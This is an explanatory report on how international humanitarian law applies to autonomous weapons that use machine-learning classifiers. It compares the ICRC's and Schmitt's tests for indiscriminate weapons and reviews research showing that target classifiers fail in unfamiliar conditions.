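# Whether AI makes autonomous weapons harder for their operators to understand and control under international humanitarian law

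## Autonomous weapons, AI targeting aids and the law that governs them

Once a person activates it, an autonomous weapon selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Landmines do this, as do the anti-missile guns on many warships. International humanitarian law (IHL) limits how parties to a war may fight and protects people who do not fight or have stopped fighting. Its duties fall on people, who must judge whether an attack is lawful before launching it. Armed forces have used autonomous weapons under this law for decades. The use of artificial intelligence in these weapons is newer, and it has raised concern that the people who launch them will not understand them or will be unable to control them.

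The definition above is close to those used by the US Department of Defense and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call it the standard view and note that it covers anti-radiation missiles, missile interceptors and even landmines, with or without AI. A group of government experts at the United Nations has agreed on similar wording for lethal systems, but no definition is universally accepted. British doctrine in 2017 reserved "autonomous" for systems that can understand higher-level intent, which let the Ministry of Defence state that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. A definition can also require that the weapon learns while in use. Lundgren and Wood object that this decides the argument in advance, because a weapon that might alter its own program in the field almost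 certainly could not pass the tests that armed forces must carry out before fielding it. The wide definition suits the question of what AI changes because it includes weapons without AI for comparison.

### From activation to strike

A loitering munition is a small armed drone that circles over an area until it finds a target. To use one against air-defence radars, a commander selects it for the mission and sets the area it may search and for how long. Someone then activates and launches it. Its receiver picks up radio signals, and its software compares each one with a target profile, the general sensor pattern that triggers a strike. Here the profile is the frequency and pulse pattern of one type of radar; in another weapon it might be the shape, heat or speed of a type of vehicle. When a signal matches, the munition dives at the source.

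The commander chooses a type of target, such as radars, and the place and period in which the munition may attack, but nobody chooses the particular radar. After activation, what the munition hits depends on what is in the area and how it appears to the sensor.

The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law*, a position paper first published in October 2025, concludes that because users do not know what will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where, they must assess in advance whether each possible strike would be lawful. The assessment must cover the whole area and period in which the weapon is active, including any relevant changes that users could reasonably foresee. For example, a radar that stands alone at launch may have an ambulance next to it two hours later. The ICRC thinks users can do this only under strict limits that keep the number of possible outcomes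 small.

Lawyers disagree about when the attack begins. The main duties apply to "attacks", which the treaty defines as acts of violence against the adversary, and such an act could begin when someone activates the weapon or when its sensor finds a match. The ICRC acknowledges the disagreement but considers each strike an attack that starts at activation, because the law requires a human assessment and activation is the last point at which the system needs a human. A weapon counts as autonomous even if an operator is still watching and can call it off.

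### Four systems that people confuse

Engineers specify what triggers a rule-based autonomous weapon. A ship's air-defence system might fire at anything that approaches above a certain speed and below a certain height, and a pressure mine goes off under more than a certain weight. The ICRC notes in a 2026 set of answers to common questions that air-defence systems generally use simple rules like these and contain no AI. A person can read such a rule and know exactly what will trigger the weapon, but not who will trigger it. A pressure mine, for example, goes off under a farmer as readily as under a soldier.

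An autonomous weapon that uses machine learning identifies targets by a rule that was learned from examples, not written by a person. It usually relies on a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. Developers collect thousands of images, label them (tank, lorry, bus) and run a training procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers until it classifies most of those examples correctly. Given a new image, the classifier returns a score for each category, say between 0 and 1, and the weapon strikes if the score for a target category passes a set threshold. If, for example, the threshold is 0.9, the weapon will strike a tank in the open that scores 0.96 but not a tank under a camouflage net that scores 0.7. Lowering the threshold to 0.65 would include the camouflaged tank, but the weapon would then also strike a combine harvester that scored 0.68 as a tank.

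A classifier's score reflects how closely the image resembles the training examples and should not be read as the probability that a strike would be lawful. People cannot read the learned pattern from the classifier's internal numbers as they would read a rule, so they find out what it will do mostly by testing it. Developers can freeze the classifier before delivery, so that the same image normally gets the same score every time, or let it keep learning in use. The ICRC is most concerned about weapons whose functioning can change after the attack has begun.

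A Russian drone that struck the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 seems to have been a weapon of this kind. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which relays a New York Times investigation, cites Ukrainian military officials, drone experts and specialists who examined the wreckage. Investigators found a small Nvidia computer inside the drone, with unencrypted, still readable object-recognition software, according to Katola (2026) in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*. Staples (2026), in the advocacy newsletter *The AI drone that killed on its own*, adds that the Russians had sent the drone to a gas station and that its software had been trained to recognise propane tanks. The drone missed the tanks, hit a wall and killed three people sheltering nearby. The wreckage contained no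 antenna, so it seems nobody could have called the drone off.

With a lock-on munition, a pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and software then tracks the vehicle and steers the munition into it, even if the radio link drops on the way. Drones in Ukraine use this to get through jamming. The software may well contain a neural network, but a person picked the target, so the munition is not an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition. The distinction can be less clear if the tracker loses the vehicle behind some trees and locks on to a different one, because no person chose the second vehicle.

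AI decision-support systems analyse data to advise a person who makes the decision. Their most relevant output here is a target recommendation, a statement that an object or person is, or probably is, a target. The same classifier could be used in an autonomous weapon, where a score above the threshold would trigger the use of force instead of displaying a recommendation. How much this difference matters depends on what the person does with the recommendation. The ICRC warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, and of users approving recommendations without scrutiny, particularly under time pressure. It also acknowledges that careful use could help civilians, for instance by gathering information about where they are or suggesting the means of attack that would harm the fewest of them.

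### The rules in the treaty

The central text is Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and covers wars between states. It does not mention autonomous weapons or AI. Six of its provisions carry most of the argument:

- Article 36 obliges a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. This is the duty of legal review.
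- Article 48 is the basic rule of distinction. The parties must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct their operations only against military objectives.
- Article 51(4) forbids indiscriminate attacks. An attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective, or uses a weapon or method that nobody can direct at one, or uses a weapon or method whose effects nobody can limit as the Protocol requires.
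- Article 51(5)(b) is the rule of proportionality. It rules out an attack if the civilian deaths, injuries and damage to expect from it would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates.
- Article 52(2) says which objects are military objectives. The object must contribute effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank is a military objective by nature. A hotel becomes one by use while troops are staying in it, and can stop being one when they leave.
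- Article 57 sets out precautions in attack. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful, must choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and must refrain from an attack that would be disproportionate. Attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is protected or that the harm would be excessive.

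Proportionality and much of Article 57 depend on what the attacker could expect beforehand, so whether a strike actually killed civilians does not settle whether it was lawful. An operator's understanding of the weapon therefore matters legally, because someone who misunderstands what the weapon will do cannot form a sound expectation of the harm.

### Whom the rules bind, and the standing of the ICRC

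According to the encyclopedia entry *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified the treaty by June 2025. Russia, China and Ukraine are parties. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey did not sign. Several of the states with the most advanced weapons are therefore not parties.

Most of the Protocol's content still applies to states that haven't joined it, as customary law, meaning rules that bind states because states generally follow them and accept them as law. The ICRC's legal casebook explains that the rules on the conduct of hostilities appear in both the Protocol and custom, and the customary versions also apply in civil wars. The ICRC's study of customary law numbers them: Rules 1 and 7 cover distinction, Rule 8 defines a military objective, Rules 11 to 13 cover indiscriminate attacks, Rule 14 covers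 proportionality, and Rules 15 to 21 cover precautions. Rule 71 prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, as distinct from indiscriminate attacks. Article 36, on legal review of new weapons, is an exception, with no numbered rule in the study. The United States reviews its new weapons under its own policy.

The ICRC, which appears often in this debate, is a private organisation under Swiss law that describes itself as neutral, impartial and independent. The Geneva Conventions give it tasks such as visiting prisoners of war. It also helps make the law, and governments negotiated the Protocols of 1977 from its *Draft Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions of August 12, 1949* (1973). Courts and military lawyers therefore take its interpretations seriously, but these are not binding, and governments sometimes reject them. US government lawyers, for example, objected to the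 method of its customary law study soon after the study appeared.

The ICRC holds that humans must determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate this to a machine. Some military lawyers disagree, reading Article 57 of Additional Protocol I as requiring an analysis without specifying who or what performs it, so a good enough machine might one day do it.

The ICRC says that existing law already prohibits weapons whose effects the user cannot understand, predict or explain. It also proposes a new treaty that would ban autonomous weapons aimed at people. It is more guarded about how existing law applies to those weapons, saying that it finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which using them against people would not carry a significant risk of violations.

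No new treaty is close. The 128 states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade, met in Geneva in November 2026 but could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from the United States and Russia. For now, the rules described above apply.

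### How armed forces use these weapons now

According to the ICRC, armed forces currently use autonomous weapons typically only against military objectives by nature, such as incoming missiles, military radars and warships. They mostly use them where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out. Many of the weapons stay in one place, and human operators supervise almost all of them in real time and can intervene. Mines are the major exception, because armies have used them with far fewer limits. The harm to civilians led most states to ban anti-personnel mines.

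Militaries are following these habits less strictly. The ICRC points to the rapid integration of AI into targeting and to work on swarms. It also says militaries want autonomous weapons, including offensive ones such as loitering munitions, for a wider range of targets and situations. Laurent Gisel, who heads its arms unit, told reporters in August 2026 that such weapons are already in use "in broader environments", with more risk to civilians.

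*World must rein in autonomous weapons* (Larson, 2026), an AFP report of 25 August, cites experts who knew of no confirmed use of fully autonomous weapons to target humans directly. Anti-personnel mines fit the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon and have killed people for generations, so the experts presumably meant newer weapons. The Zaporizhzhia drone killed three people, but according to the published account it was aiming at propane tanks, so the strike is consistent with the experts' statement.

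The nearest thing to a counterexample is a reported Ukrainian test near Bakhmut in about 2024. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) says that ten quadcopters were sent towards the front with instructions to destroy whatever they came across, and that two Russian soldiers died, but adds "if true". The source is Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, the head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center. In his account, as relayed by InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026), piloted drones flew out afterwards and found a couple of bodies, and the Ukrainians inferred that the autonomous drones had killed them. This may well have happened, but it is unconfirmed, because the evidence is a manufacturer's word and an inference from bodies at a front line where soldiers were dying of many causes.

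### The question in exact form

IHL places obligations on the commander, so the error at issue is the commander's rather than the machine's. Suppose a classifier mistakes one fishing boat in fifty for a warship. A commander who launches the weapon near a harbour without knowing this error rate has judged badly, even if every strike that day hits a warship. The commander would have judged correctly by taking the known error rate into account and activating the weapon only in waters with no fishing boats.

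The question is whether machine learning makes an operator more likely to misjudge what an attack will hit and how many civilians it will harm, or to be unable to limit or stop a strike that the law forbids. The operator here is the person who activates an autonomous weapon or approves a target recommendation. The answer may depend on whether the system is compared with a rule-based autonomous weapon on the same mission or with a weapon that a person aims. For example, the effects of a weapon with a classifier might be harder to foresee than those of a ship's anti-missile gun, but the weapon might still do better than artillery that a tired crew fires at a grid reference.

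## When a weapon or an attack counts as indiscriminate

The ICRC believes that some AI weapons are already unlawful, without any new treaty, because they are indiscriminate. It makes the case in several parts of its position paper. Put in order, the steps are:

1. Anyone who uses a weapon must direct it at a specific military objective and limit its effects as the law requires.
2. To do this, the user must be able to understand and predict what the weapon will do in the place of use.
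3. Some AI weapons make this impossible, because nobody can see how they get from sensor data to a strike, or because their functioning changes after launch.
4. Using such a weapon is therefore "tantamount to blind firing".
5. Such a weapon is therefore indiscriminate by nature, and nobody may use it anywhere.

The ICRC varies in how firmly it concludes that opacity makes a weapon indiscriminate by nature. In the paper's summary, it writes that opacity "potentially" does so. In the main text, it drops the qualifier for weapons that users cannot understand, predict or explain, then calls certain machine-learning weapons "likely" indiscriminate. The ICRC's 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* has no qualifier. The wording matters because "potentially" means that most weapons with a classifier could still be lawful.

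How unpredictable machine learning really makes a weapon is a question of fact. One can test the legal steps without answering it.

### A weapon by its nature, or one attack with it

A weapon is indiscriminate by nature if nobody can direct or limit it as the law requires, and it should fail its legal review before it is fielded. An indiscriminate attack is a commander's misuse of a weapon on one occasion, and the same weapon may be lawful in another attack. Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, gives the examples of a rifle, which is lawful even though someone may shoot a civilian with it, and a biological weapon, which is unlawful even against soldiers.

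Schmitt, then chair of the international law department at the US Naval War College, was replying to Human Rights Watch's 2012 call for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. He thought the group had confused the two prohibitions. The confusion is understandable. Townley, in *Indiscriminate Attacks and the Past, Present, and Future*, points out that outside critics often lack the attacker's targeting data, so they argue from the damage or assert that the weapon is inherently unlawful.

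To illustrate an indiscriminate attack, the ICRC describes a weapon set to strike one type of military vehicle, such as a troop carrier. The attack is indiscriminate if the commander activates the weapon where it is reasonable to expect that civilian vehicles could trigger it.

This depends heavily on the place, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the weapon's classifier recognises 90% of troop carriers and mistakes 2% of civilian lorries for them. In a valley with 10 carriers and 100 lorries, it would on average match nine carriers and two lorries, so about 18% of the matches would be civilian. If the same weapon were used on a motorway with 10 carriers and 1,000 lorries, it would match 20 lorries, and about 69% of the matches would be civilian. In a closed military zone with no lorries, none would be. A commander who knew only that the weapon classifies 98% of lorries correctly might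 expect few strikes on civilians on the motorway, but most of the strikes there would hit them.

SIPRI (2023), a peace research institute in Stockholm, reported after a workshop with legal experts that IHL sets no accuracy threshold for telling lawful targets from unlawful ones, and that the acceptable level of accuracy depends on the context.

Wood (2025), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, considers nearly the same case, an anti-tank weapon in an area with heavy construction vehicles, but is more permissive. He thinks the attack may be lawful if destroying the tanks is critical, no more discriminate weapon is available and the risk to civilians does not outweigh the military advantage. Under the ICRC's wording, the attack is already indiscriminate, so the military advantage is not weighed against the risk to civilians.

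The motorway attack would probably be unlawful on either view. The valley attack is harder to judge, since nearly one strike in five would hit a lorry. The ICRC's answer seems closer to how the law treats a pilot. A pilot who saw an 18% chance that the vehicle ahead was a civilian lorry would have to take into account the rule that doubt counts in favour of civilian status. Schmitt, writing about people rather than vehicles, reads this rule as barring an attack when the doubt would make a reasonable attacker hesitate. A commander who leaves the choice to software should probably not face an easier test. The comparison with a pilot doesn't settle the question, though, because Schmitt also lets the attacker consider the target's military value.

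The ICRC adds that it is also indiscriminate to activate the weapon without knowing what else could trigger it. Opacity matters here, unlike in the valley, where the commander knows exactly what will go wrong. But a commander can sometimes solve the problem without learning more about the weapon. On a stretch of open sea that contains only enemy warships, nothing else can trigger it, however its classifier would classify a fishing boat.

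### What "by nature" requires

The ICRC asks whether users could comply with the law in all of the normal or expected circumstances of the weapon's use. Schmitt would make a ban much harder to justify. He considers a weapon unlawful in itself only if there are "no circumstances, given its intended use", in which someone could use it discriminately. He argues that even a weapon that cannot tell a civilian from a soldier can pass this test, because some battlefields have no civilians. His examples are an attack on a tank formation in a remote desert and use by warships far from shipping routes. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual similarly treats weapons as indiscriminate in themselves only if they are incapable of lawful use.

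The words "given its intended use" make Schmitt's reading less permissive than it looks. An anti-personnel weapon designed for cities is indiscriminate by nature if it cannot tell civilians from combatants, even though someone could in theory send it into an evacuated city. A weapon meant for places without civilians must have something that keeps it there, such as a short range or a programmed boundary. The United States also considers intended use. In answering a SIPRI questionnaire, the U.S. Department of Defense (2017) cited a Navy instruction that has lawyers check whether each new weapon's intended use is lawful.

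The two readings therefore agree about many weapons with a single kind of use. They differ over weapons such as an anti-tank drone that a state expects to use both in open desert and on roads with civilian traffic. The drone would fail the ICRC's test until the state ruled out using it on the roads. Under Schmitt's test it would pass, and protection for civilians on the roads would depend on the ban on indiscriminate attacks.

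The table applies both tests to some AI weapons. Several entries are inferences, since neither the ICRC nor Schmitt discusses all of these cases.

| Weapon | Under the ICRC's test | Under Schmitt's test |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen classifier, for warships on the open sea | Lawful if users can understand and predict its errors | Lawful |
| Frozen classifier, for tanks in the desert and on busy roads | Unlawful unless the state rules out the roads | Lawful, though an attack on the roads may not be |
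| Anti-personnel weapon for cities that cannot tell civilians from combatants | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Weapon that strikes anything that moves, for empty desert only | Unlawful, because "anything that moves" does not describe a military objective | Lawful if something confines it to the desert |
| Weapon that keeps learning after launch, for empty desert only | Probably unlawful | Lawful if something confines it to the desert |

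A drawback of Schmitt's reading is that a state can get a weapon through review by describing its intended use narrowly, and then rely on commanders to keep to that use. A test based on "expected" use is harder to manipulate, because a state that issues a drone to every brigade can hardly claim to expect that it will be used only in deserts.

But the word "all" makes the ICRC's test very strict. Read literally, the test might also prohibit much unguided artillery, which armies expect to fire near towns. It is also hard to reconcile with the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, which SIPRI quotes. According to that commentary, whether an attack is indiscriminate depends in most cases on how people use the weapons, and its examples of the exceptions were bacteriological warfare and poisoned drinking water. Some lawyers go further and doubt that the general rule makes any weapon illegal without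 a specific rule against that weapon. Several experts at SIPRI's workshop thought that the ban on indiscriminate use does the "heavy lifting". Schmitt's reading seems closer to the law as states have applied it, but the ICRC's may be the better rule for lawyers reviewing a weapon that its owner plans to use almost anywhere.

### What counts as "a specific military objective"

Lawyers have traditionally taken "a specific military objective" to mean one person or object that the attacker has identified as a lawful target. No autonomous weapon could meet that standard, with or without AI, because its user never picks the particular person or object it attacks. This reading would outlaw the anti-missile guns on warships, which very few people want to ban.

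Some of the experts at SIPRI's workshop therefore let the phrase cover a class of objects, such as tanks. Others warned that the Protocol forbids attackers to treat several clearly separate military objectives in a town as one when bombarding it. They thought this might rule out a weapon programmed to strike multiple distinct targets on one mission.

The United States has told other governments that a commander may use an autonomous weapon against targets the commander did not know of when activating it. According to SIPRI's summary of the American view, it is enough that the weapon strikes only what fits its target profile and only within an area set beforehand. If this view is right, the user must foresee what kind of thing the weapon will hit and roughly where, but need not know which tank it will hit or exactly when. Machine learning then causes a legal problem to the extent that it makes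 the weapon strike things outside the intended class.

### From "cannot explain" to "cannot direct"

The ICRC objects to weapons whose output the user cannot "understand, predict or explain". The Protocol's rules on indiscriminate attacks contain none of these words. A duty to predict follows fairly directly from the duties to direct a weapon and limit its effects, because people cannot limit effects they do not foresee. It is less clear that a duty to explain also follows from them.

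A weapon can be indiscriminate even if its operators can explain what it does. Anyone could explain the output of a weapon that strikes everything that moves, yet the experts at SIPRI's workshop broadly agreed that such a weapon would be indiscriminate by nature. Artillery suggests that operators don't need a full explanation to avoid indiscriminate attacks. A gunner cannot say why one shell landed forty metres beyond the last, but firing tables give the usual scatter at each range, and the gunner can use them to decide whether a target is too close to a village.

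A weapon's classifier might mistake 2% of lorries for troop carriers without anyone being able to explain why it picks one lorry and ignores the next. A commander who knows the error rate and the local traffic can still work out what the weapon will probably hit, and can therefore refuse to use it on a motorway but use it in an area closed to civilian traffic.

This is not much like firing blind. An artillery shell "blindly fired" is a standard example of an indiscriminate attack, and SIPRI also quotes it. The gunner is at fault in that case, because the shell is a lawful weapon. To show that an AI weapon is indiscriminate by nature, the ICRC would need to show that people can only fire it blindly.

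Wood extends the idea of known errors to an imaginary attack on a command centre in a city. The building usually has five to ten civilians inside. A guided bomb would kill everyone there. The alternative is a small armed drone that recognises uniforms reliably but sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol, so the attacker expects it to shoot three to five civilians. Wood argues that the attacker directs either weapon at the command centre, and that the civilian deaths are foreseen, incidental harm in both cases. Since the drone would kill fewer civilians, he thinks choosing the bomb would be illegal. He thinks the question about any such weapon is "whether it is predictable enough for a particular mission".

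The example shows that a weapon can make known mistakes and still spare more civilians than the alternative. But this argument depends on treating the building as the target. If each strike is a separate attack, as the ICRC holds, then the drone's shot at a cleaner is an attack on a civilian, and the commander foresaw it. Wood replies that the attacker is the person who launched the drone, not the drone, and that this person aimed at the building. This reply works less well for a weapon that searches a wide area for vehicles, because there is no building to aim at. The objectives could only be the troop carriers, and hitting a lorry twenty kilometres from the nearest carrier is not incidental to an attack on that carrier.

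The ICRC's best answer to the known error rate is to accept it in principle but ask how anyone knows that it will hold. The ICRC's submission to the UN allows for some error, since it requires users to predict effects only "with a reasonable degree of certainty" and includes the risk of error among the things they must understand. But a rate of 2% is an average over test images. A classifier with that average might be wrong about one lorry in fifty in all conditions, or it might be nearly perfect by day and wrong about half of all lorries in snow at dusk. A commander who attacks in snow at dusk needs to know which is true, and cannot tell from the average.

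The ICRC compares autonomous weapons with precision-guided bombs. Someone who knows how a bomb is guided can foresee that false signals may mislead a GPS-guided one, or that smoke may interfere with a laser-guided one. In the same way, the ICRC argues, the user of an autonomous weapon must know how its sensors and algorithms cope with darkness, weather and deception. This demand is more modest than requiring an explanation of every output, and much more convincing. A classifier's errors depend on what it encounters in a particular place, where the enemy can deliberately mislead it, whereas shells scatter by the same physics from one place to the next.

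On this reading, the argument holds when nobody knows the weapon's error rate under the conditions of the attack, but it does not show that every opaque weapon is impossible to direct at a specific military objective.

The argument applies best to weapons that keep learning after launch, because their software may no longer match what was tested. Several experts at SIPRI's workshop considered such weapons indiscriminate however they are used. A few disagreed, saying that self-learning could make a weapon more reliable if the state had tested and reviewed that capability beforehand. On Schmitt's reading, even these weapons would be banned only if users could not confine them to places without civilians. A small battery might confine a weapon by limiting its range, whatever its software learns.

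The ICRC also wants explainable weapons because lawyers who review a weapon must consider the duties that apply after an attack as well as before it. If a drone hits a bus, investigators will learn little about why from a program that nobody can interpret. This is a good argument for explainability, but it concerns finding out what went wrong, and a weapon that is hard to investigate is not necessarily hard to aim.

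### Mines and rockets as precedents

The ICRC looks for precedents in how states have regulated mines. In 1907 states agreed that contact mines at sea must become harmless if the user loses control of them. They adopted a protocol on landmines in 1980 and a stricter version in 1996, with rules on fencing, monitoring and how long mines may stay active. Most states decided that these rules were not enough and agreed in 1997 to ban anti-personnel mines altogether. There is no such ban on anti-vehicle mines.

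This history supports the ICRC's call for a new treaty better than its claim about existing law. For ninety years states mainly restricted mines rather than banning them, and those that wanted a complete ban on one kind wrote a treaty to get it. Mines kill civilians because they can lie in the ground for years after the soldiers have gone, not because pressure plates are hard to understand. For AI weapons, this suggests that limits on time, place and type of target matter just as much when the software is simple.

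The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans weapons that scatter small bombs, called submunitions, over an area. It exempts munitions with fewer than ten submunitions if, among other conditions, each can detect and engage a single target object and has electronic features to destroy and deactivate itself. The ICRC counts sensor-fused munitions, which work this way, as autonomous weapons. In that treaty, states therefore accepted a weapon's ability to find its own target as one of the safeguards against indiscriminate effects.

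Inaccurate missiles are a closer match for a classifier with a known error rate. Schmitt uses the Scud missiles that Iraq fired in the Gulf War of 1990–91 to show that an attack can be indiscriminate even when the weapon is not. The missiles were not indiscriminate by nature, because Iraq could lawfully have fired them at troops in the open desert, and some did strike very large military installations without seriously endangering civilians. Firing them towards cities was plainly unlawful, even though the cities contained military objectives, because the missiles could not reliably hit those objectives.

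Schmitt also notes that the standard rises as weapons improve. Many of the bombs dropped from high altitude in the Second World War would count as indiscriminate today. An error rate that is tolerable in the first AI weapons may become unacceptable once better ones are common.

In 2007 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia ruled on a comparable weapon when it convicted Milan Martić, a leader of the Serbs in Croatia, of crimes that included rocket attacks on Zagreb in May 1995. The rockets were unguided and carried cluster warheads, and Martić's forces fired them from near the limit of their range. The judges found the rocket to be an indiscriminate weapon because of both its characteristics and the firing range in that instance, and they stressed the effect of using it in a densely populated city. Under that approach, an attack in a city would be unlawful if the weapon relied on a classifier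 that works in open country but fails in city traffic, and the judges would not need to decide whether the weapon was lawful anywhere else.

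## Understanding and predicting what an AI weapon will do

A commander who knows how often a weapon's classifier fails in snow at dusk can decide whether to launch it in those conditions. Critics of AI weapons doubt that commanders can know such things, and usually respond by demanding weapons that people can "understand" and "predict". There is "significant ambiguity" about what these words mean, according to *Mystery Machines* (2020), an announcement by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. The study it announced, Holland Michel's *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), starts from the widely held view that AI should do what people expect it to do, and for reasons they can understand. A weapon can meet one of these demands without meeting the other.

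### What there is to understand

A person understands an AI weapon's internal computation if they can follow how the numbers in its classifier turn an image into a score. Understanding the weapon's behaviour means knowing what it will treat as a target, how often it gets this wrong and in what conditions it fails. A commander also has to know what will be at the site of the attack, what the weather will be like and how the enemy might try to deceive the weapon.

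Suppose a munition finds troop carriers by the heat of their engines, and trials have shown that it confuses warm tractors with troop carriers. Forty tractors will be harvesting in the target area after dark. A commander who knows both facts has enough information to call off the attack without following any of the munition's computation. An engineer could trace every step of that computation and still not know that the tractors will be there.

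The ICRC's position paper lists what users must understand before an attack: how the sensors work, what the target profile is, how the weapon reacts to spoofing and other countermeasures, and what effects to expect in the circumstances, including the risk of error, malfunction or tampering. Nearly all of this concerns how the weapon behaves or where it is used. The same is true of the ICRC's comparison with guided bombs. A pilot must know what can throw such a bomb off course but is not expected to read its software.

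Anyone who knows that a laser-guided bomb steers towards reflected laser light can work out, without a trial, that smoke will be a problem. Knowing that a machine-learning classifier compares images with patterns from its training is much less help, because nobody can deduce from that whether snow will cause more errors than rain. A commander using a weapon with a classifier has to find this out from testing.

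In *Targeting in the Black Box* (Lieber Institute, 2024), West Point professor Scott Sullivan gives three reasons why an AI system may be opaque. Its owner may keep its workings secret, its users may lack the technical training to understand them, or the workings may not match human ways of thinking. Secrecy and lack of training affect older weapons too; few officers could read a radar-guided missile's software even if the manufacturer let them. Neural networks add the mismatch with human thinking, because one output can take millions of calculations that correspond to nothing a person would call a reason.

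In Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, Emily Defina, a legal adviser at the ICRC, repeats the stronger claim that machine-learning weapons are "unpredictable by design" because they generate their own rules and can keep learning in use. The phrase fits a weapon that learns after launch but poorly describes a frozen classifier, which normally gives the same image the same score every time. A frozen classifier is still hard to predict because nobody has seen the images it will receive in the next attack.

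### Reliable in tests, unpredictable elsewhere

Reliability is how often a system does what it was designed to do under stated conditions. Predictability is how well a user can foresee what the system will do, and with what effects, where it is used. A pressure mine is reliable if it goes off almost every time something heavy enough presses on it, but the soldier who buries it cannot foresee who will set it off. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) points out that all autonomous weapons bring some unpredictability of this kind. Existing ones generally use simple rules, so this unpredictability does not come from AI.

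A weapon that uses machine learning can also be unpredictable in a way that doesn't show in its test scores. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a neural network to identify 40 models of civilian car, bus and lorry in radar images of the ground. Random guessing would be right 2.5% of the time. The training images came from two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil. The network identified 96.8% of the vehicles correctly in new images from those two scenes, but only 22.8% in images from a factory, a city and a wood.

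To find out why, Shaya blanked out the vehicles and trained the network on the background alone. It still identified 75.6% of the missing vehicles correctly in the familiar scenes, but only 6.9% in the new ones. The ground around each vehicle differed enough for the network to use it as a clue, but that clue didn't help in new scenes. Including the background even lowered accuracy there, which rose to 30.8% when Shaya blanked out the background instead of the vehicles.

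The same thing happens with a set of radar images of ten military vehicles that researchers have used to test their methods for more than 25 years. Shaya's network scored 99.1% on it, and still scored 73.3% with the vehicles blanked out. A larger model, which its developers had pre-trained on about 180,000 radar images, relied on the background even more, scoring 79.2% without the vehicles. Its score on the original images was also 99.1%, so comparing the two models on those images would not have revealed the difference.

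These figures probably exaggerate how badly a weapon would do. Telling 40 civilian models apart is harder than telling a tank from a lorry, and confusing one make of lorry with another would not matter in a weapon designed to find tanks. But no one could have predicted the fall to 22.8% from the score of 96.8%, and a commander would need to foresee a fall of that kind.

### What machine learning adds

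In training, a target classifier learns whatever pattern separates the labelled examples, which may be the shape of a turret or the texture of the field behind it. If engineers instead write a rule that a ship's gun should fire at anything above a certain speed, a colleague can notice that the rule would include a fast civilian aircraft and get it changed. Nobody writes down the rule a classifier learns, so a reviewer can't find and remove any reliance on the field by reading it.

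A bad pattern does no visible harm until conditions differ from those in the training data. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of radar recognition, reports that models often do worse when the viewing angle, the sensor settings or the vehicle's configuration changes, partly because they rely on correlations that hold only within one set of data. Even small changes of angle can alter which parts of a vehicle reflect most strongly. Shaya measured the effect of changing the angle while keeping the amount of training data constant. When the radar pointed down at the same angle as in training, the network identified more than 80% of the vehicles correctly. Accuracy fell to 57% at 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees.

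More worryingly for weapons, the same experiments found that adding images of some vehicles could make the network worse at recognising others. Shaya gave the network images of most of the vehicles at the angle used in the test, but left a few vehicles out. At a gap of 45 degrees, it recognised only 9.0% of the vehicles left out, compared with 22.4% when it had no images of any vehicle at that angle. It mostly mistook them for the vehicles it had images of. An army is likely to collect more images of enemy tanks than of every local make of lorry. If the effect carries over to weapons, adding missing images of tanks could make mistakes about lorries more common.

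Camouflage has a similar effect in ordinary photographs. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. On a standard measure that combines finding the vehicle with naming its type, the detector scored 86.6 out of 100 for vehicles without camouflage and 56.8 for vehicles under branches, nets or special camouflage covers. Most of the photographs were close-ups in which a person could still see the vehicle clearly, so the detector's main difficulty was telling similar types apart.

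The researchers then used a generative image model to add artificial camouflage to some of the training photographs. The score on real camouflage rose to 69.9, and the score on vehicles without camouflage did not fall. Even black bars drawn across the photographs raised the camouflage score to 62.6. Developers can therefore prepare a classifier for a change they anticipate, though here the score recovered less than half of what it had lost to camouflage. The test was small, with 303 camouflaged photographs and one type of detector.

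Developers cannot assume that the model that does best in ordinary tests, or the largest model, will cope best when conditions change. *SULAND v2* (2026) compared programs that detect landmines in photographs taken by drones and ground robots. It found that the programs ranked differently in familiar and unfamiliar conditions, and that using a larger model did not consistently help with unfamiliar ones.

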